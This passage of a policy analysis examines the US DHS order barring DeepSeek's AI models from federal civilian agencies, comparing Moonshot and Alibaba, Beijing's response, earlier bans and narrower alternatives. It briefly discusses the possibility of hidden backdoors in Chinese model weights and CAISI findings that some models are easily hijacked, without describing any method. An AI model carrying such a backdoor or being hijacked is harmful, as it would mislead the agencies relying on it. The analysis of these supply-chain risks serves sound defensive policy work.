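American agencies could also use models from other Chinese companies. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, the Hangzhou technology company, makes Qwen. Both companies run online chatbots and publish model weights. The DHS order, as reported, mentions neither company, so it doesn't stop a civilian agency from using Kimi or Qwen.

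### Which reasons fit Moonshot and Alibaba?

Most of Mullin's reasons fit these companies about as well as they fit DeepSeek.

| DHS's reason | Does it fit Moonshot and Alibaba? |
|---|---|
| The company is in China, under Chinese law | Yes |
| Its servers are in China | Partly, because Alibaba also sells access to Qwen from data centres abroad |
| Its service collects account details and prompts | Yes, like any online chatbot |
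| Its models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Its iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Unknown, because NowSecure's study was of DeepSeek's app |

If an agency used Qwen through Alibaba's data centre in Singapore, its prompts would not go straight to China, but Chinese officials might still get them by pressing Alibaba's head office to fetch them.

The security tests don't set DeepSeek's models apart from other Chinese models either. In July 2026, CAISI judged that both DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 were probably easier to hijack than GLM-5.2.

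DeepSeek's record on data protection would have been a better reason to single it out. The company left a database of chat histories open to the internet and sent South Koreans' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without proper consent. Mullin mentioned neither incident in the passages reporters quoted.

### Why did DHS name only DeepSeek?

DHS has not said why it chose DeepSeek. Part of the reason is probably that, under the law, the FASC builds a case against a particular supplier and gives it 30 days to object. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains that the first order to follow a FASC recommendation, against Acronis, also covered a single company and its related parties. To ban Kimi and Qwen as well, the FASC would have needed a case against each developer, but it could have worked on several cases at once, so the procedure doesn't explain why DeepSeek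 came first.

DHS probably named DeepSeek alone because it was the best known. In early 2025, agencies, states and members of Congress were all writing rules about DeepSeek by name, when few American officials had heard of Kimi. Two of the three sources that Bot Mutiny names from the order's footnotes, NowSecure's study and the House committee's report, date from that year and are about DeepSeek. Anyone researching Chinese AI then would have found much more material on DeepSeek than on its rivals. Officials were also more likely to have tried DeepSeek's chatbot than any other Chinese one.

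The government may also have classified evidence against DeepSeek in particular. The anonymous State Department official who accused the company of helping China's military and intelligence services implied that it does. But officials also considered other Chinese AI developers dangerous. The interagency committee that approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List also approved adding more than 100 other companies. These included developers of AI models as well as chipmakers, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which retold Reuters's report in detail.

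DHS may also have named only DeepSeek for diplomatic reasons, since a ban on all Chinese AI would have angered Beijing more than a ban on one company that several agencies had already blocked. The timing only weakly supports this. DHS waited 87 days to publish the order, but such a delay isn't necessarily a sign of diplomatic caution. The order on Acronis, a Swiss company, was published on September 18, 2025, 69 days after it took effect, according to Morgan Lewis. DHS also published the DeepSeek order about four weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet in Shenzhen, with AI expected to be on the agenda, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. Officials who wanted to protect that meeting could have waited another month.

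The procedure and DeepSeek's fame are enough to explain why the order names only one company. Diplomacy may help explain why no order against Moonshot or Alibaba has followed, but the FASC works largely in secret and could have cases against them under way.

### Was the ban really about competition?

Some commentators connect the ban to competition between American and Chinese AI companies. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) discusses the ban alongside American firms' complaints about distillation, a practice the White House's technology adviser has called "malicious exploitation" of American technology.

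The government's most detailed public complaint is the advisory that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued on September 8, 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes its claim that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from leading American models since at least late 2024. CISA also decides which agencies may keep DeepSeek products.

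Distillation is still unlikely to be the main reason for the ban. Mullin's order predates the advisory and does not mention distillation. If DHS had wanted to punish companies for distillation, it would also have had a reason to act against the other five. The ban wouldn't stop the copying either, because DeepSeek can send questions to an American model without having federal customers. The accusations may have made officials more hostile to DeepSeek, but there is no public evidence of how much this mattered.

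The delay in adding DeepSeek to the Entity List is more revealing. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, so a listing could have made it harder for DeepSeek to get American chips and tools. The DHS order only takes away federal civilian customers, who can download the models for free anyway.

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the interagency committee had also approved the memory-chip maker CXMT for blacklisting. The committee has members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments, according to Guancha. A Reuters source said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. As of June 2026, Commerce had added nothing to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck,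 a researcher at CSIS, called this the longest gap in more than a decade.

The administration had a much stronger measure ready, blacklisting DeepSeek, but chose not to use it because it put calm trade relations first. This counts against the idea that the DHS order was mainly about competition. It also makes the government's most serious allegations harder to interpret, because the administration held back even though some of its officials were sure that DeepSeek was helping Chinese spies.

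The DHS order might have been a milder substitute for the blacklisting, because it let the administration act against DeepSeek with little harm to trade. The order probably wasn't a reaction to Reuters's June 16 story, because the FASC probably had to notify DeepSeek by about June 24 and would have needed time before that to review the company. But officials could have known about the delay months before Reuters did. The two decisions could also be unrelated, since different bodies made them under different laws.

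### How did Beijing respond?

China's Ministry of Commerce objected on October 20, the same day as the Foreign Ministry. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of "abusing administrative means to suppress Chinese enterprises". The ministry urged the United States to revoke the measure and use the two countries' AI dialogue. It also said Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate.

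The ministry's claim about obeying local laws is hard to reconcile with South Korea's findings against DeepSeek. Its complaint of discrimination is stronger, because DHS barred one company for risks that others share. But China also excludes individual American suppliers on security grounds. In 2023, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the chipmaker Micron and published little of its evidence.

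The ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies but did not name any. In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), the ministry says it would take them in response to actions that cause "substantive harm" to China's interests. That condition lets Beijing do nothing, since DeepSeek probably had very little federal business to lose. The Associated Press mentions a Chinese plan to restrict exports of some advanced AI models, but Beijing had proposed it the week before the ban became public.

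### What did the earlier American rules cover?

Most American rules before the DHS order applied to DeepSeek's app or service, or to government devices. NASA's chief AI officer issued one of the first on January 31, 2025. According to Inside Global Tech, the memo barred staff from using DeepSeek on government equipment or with any agency data. The data restriction also covers an engineer who pastes a NASA document into DeepSeek on a home computer.

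The US Navy went further and told its people to "refrain from downloading, installing, or using the DeepSeek model in any capacity". Read literally, this covers running a copy of the weights on an isolated laptop. At about the same time, the House of Representatives' administrative office told staff not to install DeepSeek on official devices. The DHS order doesn't apply to the House because the House is not part of the executive branch.

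Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. LaHood said it would "ban the app from federal workers' phones", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Bill Seeks to Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*. A similar Senate bill would have covered all executive agencies. According to Congress Docket, the Office of Management and Budget would have had 60 days to write standards for removing the app, in consultation with CISA and other bodies.

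Some states also banned DeepSeek. Texas barred it from government devices in January 2025, and about a year later added many other Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, to its list. Virginia issued its ban, Executive Order 46, on February 11, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists among the governor's reasons possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted data and the model's weakness to jailbreaks. The first two reasons concern DeepSeek's service and app. Jailbreaks also work on copies of the model that others run, but the governor still limited the ban to state devices and networks.

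Section 6604 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual defence law, covers the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems* reproduces the text. The section tells the Director of National Intelligence to write standards that require agencies to remove any "covered application" from their national security systems, so it does not ban anything directly, despite its title. The first standards were due within 60 days of the act becoming law, by February 2026.

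Congress defined a covered application as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", but did not say whether this includes the model weights. "Application" ordinarily means a program that people use, such as DeepSeek's phone app, rather than a file of numbers. An intelligence agency could therefore argue that the section does not stop it from running R1 on its own machines, though the director could still forbid that under other powers.

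The section's exceptions for national security and research must come with standards for reducing the risk. Intelligence analysts therefore have a standing way to get permission to study DeepSeek's app, which civilian researchers lack. This is a little odd, since the intelligence agencies hold more sensitive secrets.

### How much DeepSeek use was there to remove?

ChinaTechNews's *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order covers 102 agencies. The article found no public disclosure that any federal agency had been running DeepSeek's models or software in its working systems before the order.

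That is some evidence that agencies had no large, official DeepSeek projects, because they publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. It is much weaker evidence about other uses, since an inventory would not include an official who tried the chatbot for ten minutes, or a model that the agency didn't know was inside a vendor's product.

The order probably did little to reduce use of DeepSeek's hosted service at agencies such as NASA and Commerce, which had already blocked it. At agencies without a block, the benefit depends on how many people were using DeepSeek, and DHS has published no estimate. The order's effect is most uncertain for third-party products that use DeepSeek. Earlier rules mostly ignored these products, and the order could affect many of them, but DHS's argument about data applies least to those that run on American servers.

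CISA could answer part of this question by publishing how many agencies reported finding DeepSeek, or how many asked for exceptions, without naming any system. If very few had asked for exceptions, that would suggest that the ban hardly disrupted agencies' work, and perhaps also that they had little to remove.

### What narrower rules could DHS have chosen?

DHS could have banned only the hosted service, or allowed copies of the weights under conditions. It could also have addressed all Chinese suppliers, which would have been broader than its order in one way but more consistent with its reasons.

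| Rule | Would it stop prompts reaching DeepSeek? | Would it deal with possible backdoors? | Hardest part to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban only the hosted service | Yes, if vendors comply | No | Vendors' unseen connections to DeepSeek |
| Ban the service and approve each local copy | Yes, if vendors comply | It would limit the damage | Checking every set-up |
| DHS's order | Yes, if vendors comply | Only in DeepSeek's models | Renamed or modified models |
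| Ban all AI from Chinese developers | Yes, if vendors comply | Only in Chinese models | Deciding what counts as Chinese |

A narrower rule could ban only DeepSeek's hosted service. Agencies would block its app and website, and their contracts would forbid vendors from sending government text to DeepSeek. This would address almost all of DHS's argument about data. The contracts would also have to cover backup hosts, or a routing service could still send an occasional prompt to China. DHS could also forbid vendors from using any other host under Chinese control, which would protect prompts better than a rule about one company.

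The Czech Republic came close to this design. In July 2025, its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, warned against DeepSeek's app, website and programming interface. The warning reportedly exempted DeepSeek's open models if their source code was available for inspection and users ran them locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers.

NÚKIB's exemption depends on where the data goes, which is consistent with the argument about Chinese law. The condition about source code is less useful, because inspecting the code could reveal malicious program code but not a backdoor in the weights. By letting organisations use the models, NÚKIB therefore accepts some risk of hidden behaviour.

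Other governments have mostly written shorter rules. In February 2025, Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from government systems and devices, and Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek. South Korea limited its use on government computers because of worries about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times. A short rule is easy to announce but can leave staff unsure whether a downloaded model counts as a product.

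A narrower rule could let agencies use approved local copies of DeepSeek's model. A central team would download the official files, confirm that nobody had altered them, and load them using code it had reviewed. The team would run the model on a server that couldn't open outside connections, without tools for sending email or browsing the web. Staff could use the model to summarise documents, but a programmer would have to check any code the model wrote before an agency used it.

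A backdoor could still distort the model's answers, so an agency should not use it for decisions where a subtle error could do serious harm. Each agency would need skilled staff to run such a system safely, and many small agencies have few of them. CISA could reduce this burden by approving one setup for all 102 agencies.

DHS's exception process could produce something similar, because agencies must describe how they would reduce the risk. But CISA decides each request separately, and the request period may have ended before the public knew about the order. A standing approval with published conditions would be more useful to an agency that found a good use for a model in 2027.

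The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill, would cover a class of suppliers by listing AI tools from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would treat the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen like DeepSeek, which fits DHS's reasoning about Chinese law and possible backdoors better than an order against one company does.

If the order names only DeepSeek, a vendor can follow it without reducing the supply-chain risk. Suppose an American company sells the Treasury a document-summarising tool that runs DeepSeek's R1 on American servers. If the company replaces R1 with Alibaba's Qwen, the tool complies, but the Treasury still relies on weights from a developer that the Chinese state can pressure.

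The invented probabilities from the comparison of Chinese and American models show how much this could matter. If a Chinese model has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor and an American one 0.1%, and half the vendors switch to each, the average chance falls to:

(0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 0.1%) = 1.05%

The order would then remove slightly less than half of this risk, even if every vendor obeyed it.

Under a class rule, officials would have to decide whether to include a company that had moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore, or an American model trained further on Qwen's answers. The rule would also leave agencies with fewer cheap models to choose from.

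GSA's new contract clause already includes a partial class rule. It sets requirements on the origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control of AI products, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. The exception for fully open models doesn't cover open-weight models such as Kimi and Qwen, so a vendor can't avoid these requirements by using them. GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of contracts through which agencies buy many everyday products.

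GSA's clause applies to purchases, so it wouldn't affect an official who downloaded Qwen for free. The DHS order doesn't cover that case either.

GSA's clause also lets officials judge a model by how it behaves. Will reports that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use of a model at any time. Such a rule could catch an easily hijacked model from any country and would reward developers for fixing their models. Officials would still have to consider whether they trust the supplier, because tests can miss a backdoor.

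### What does the broad rule gain, and what does it cost?

The main advantage of DHS's rule is that it is simple to explain. Every official can understand "Do not use DeepSeek", but "use DeepSeek only through an approved host with no Chinese backup" requires knowledge that most don't have. Many people also confuse the model with the app. Someone who heard that the agency had approved DeepSeek might download the app and start sending text to China.

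The rule also spares agencies from monitoring where each vendor sends prompts. A vendor can change hosts quickly, and an agency might not notice. If a product contains no DeepSeek model, its vendor has much less reason to send prompts to DeepSeek.

However, Udinmwen singles out third-party products as the hard part of enforcing the rule. A narrower ban, covering only the hosted service, would avoid much of that work because an agency would only have to find connections to DeepSeek. Under the DHS order, it also has to find models that vendors may have renamed, retrained or compressed, and decide which of them count as "DeepSeek implementations".

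The ban denies agencies some cheap, capable models, such as V4 Pro. This would matter most to an agency that wanted to process millions of documents on its own machines, because it would need weights it could download and couldn't simply switch to a private American model. It could use another open-weight model, so the loss is smaller than if DeepSeek were the only supplier. Zhang reports that Chinese experts expect American restrictions to raise AI costs and hurt innovation. Any such effect from this order should be small, since American companies and universities may still use the models in their other work.

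The order's harm to security research is harder to justify. CAISI's parent, NIST, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so the order appears to cover the copies of DeepSeek's weights that CAISI needs for its tests. Sixteen days before the order's date, CAISI published its comparison of GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4. There is no public record of whether it has asked for an exception. Private companies will keep using DeepSeek's models whatever DHS does, and CAISI's tests are among the best information they have about the dangers. DHS could avoid this problem by making a standing exception for research on isolated machines, as Congress did for the intelligence agencies. Research on those machines would not send officials' prompts to China.
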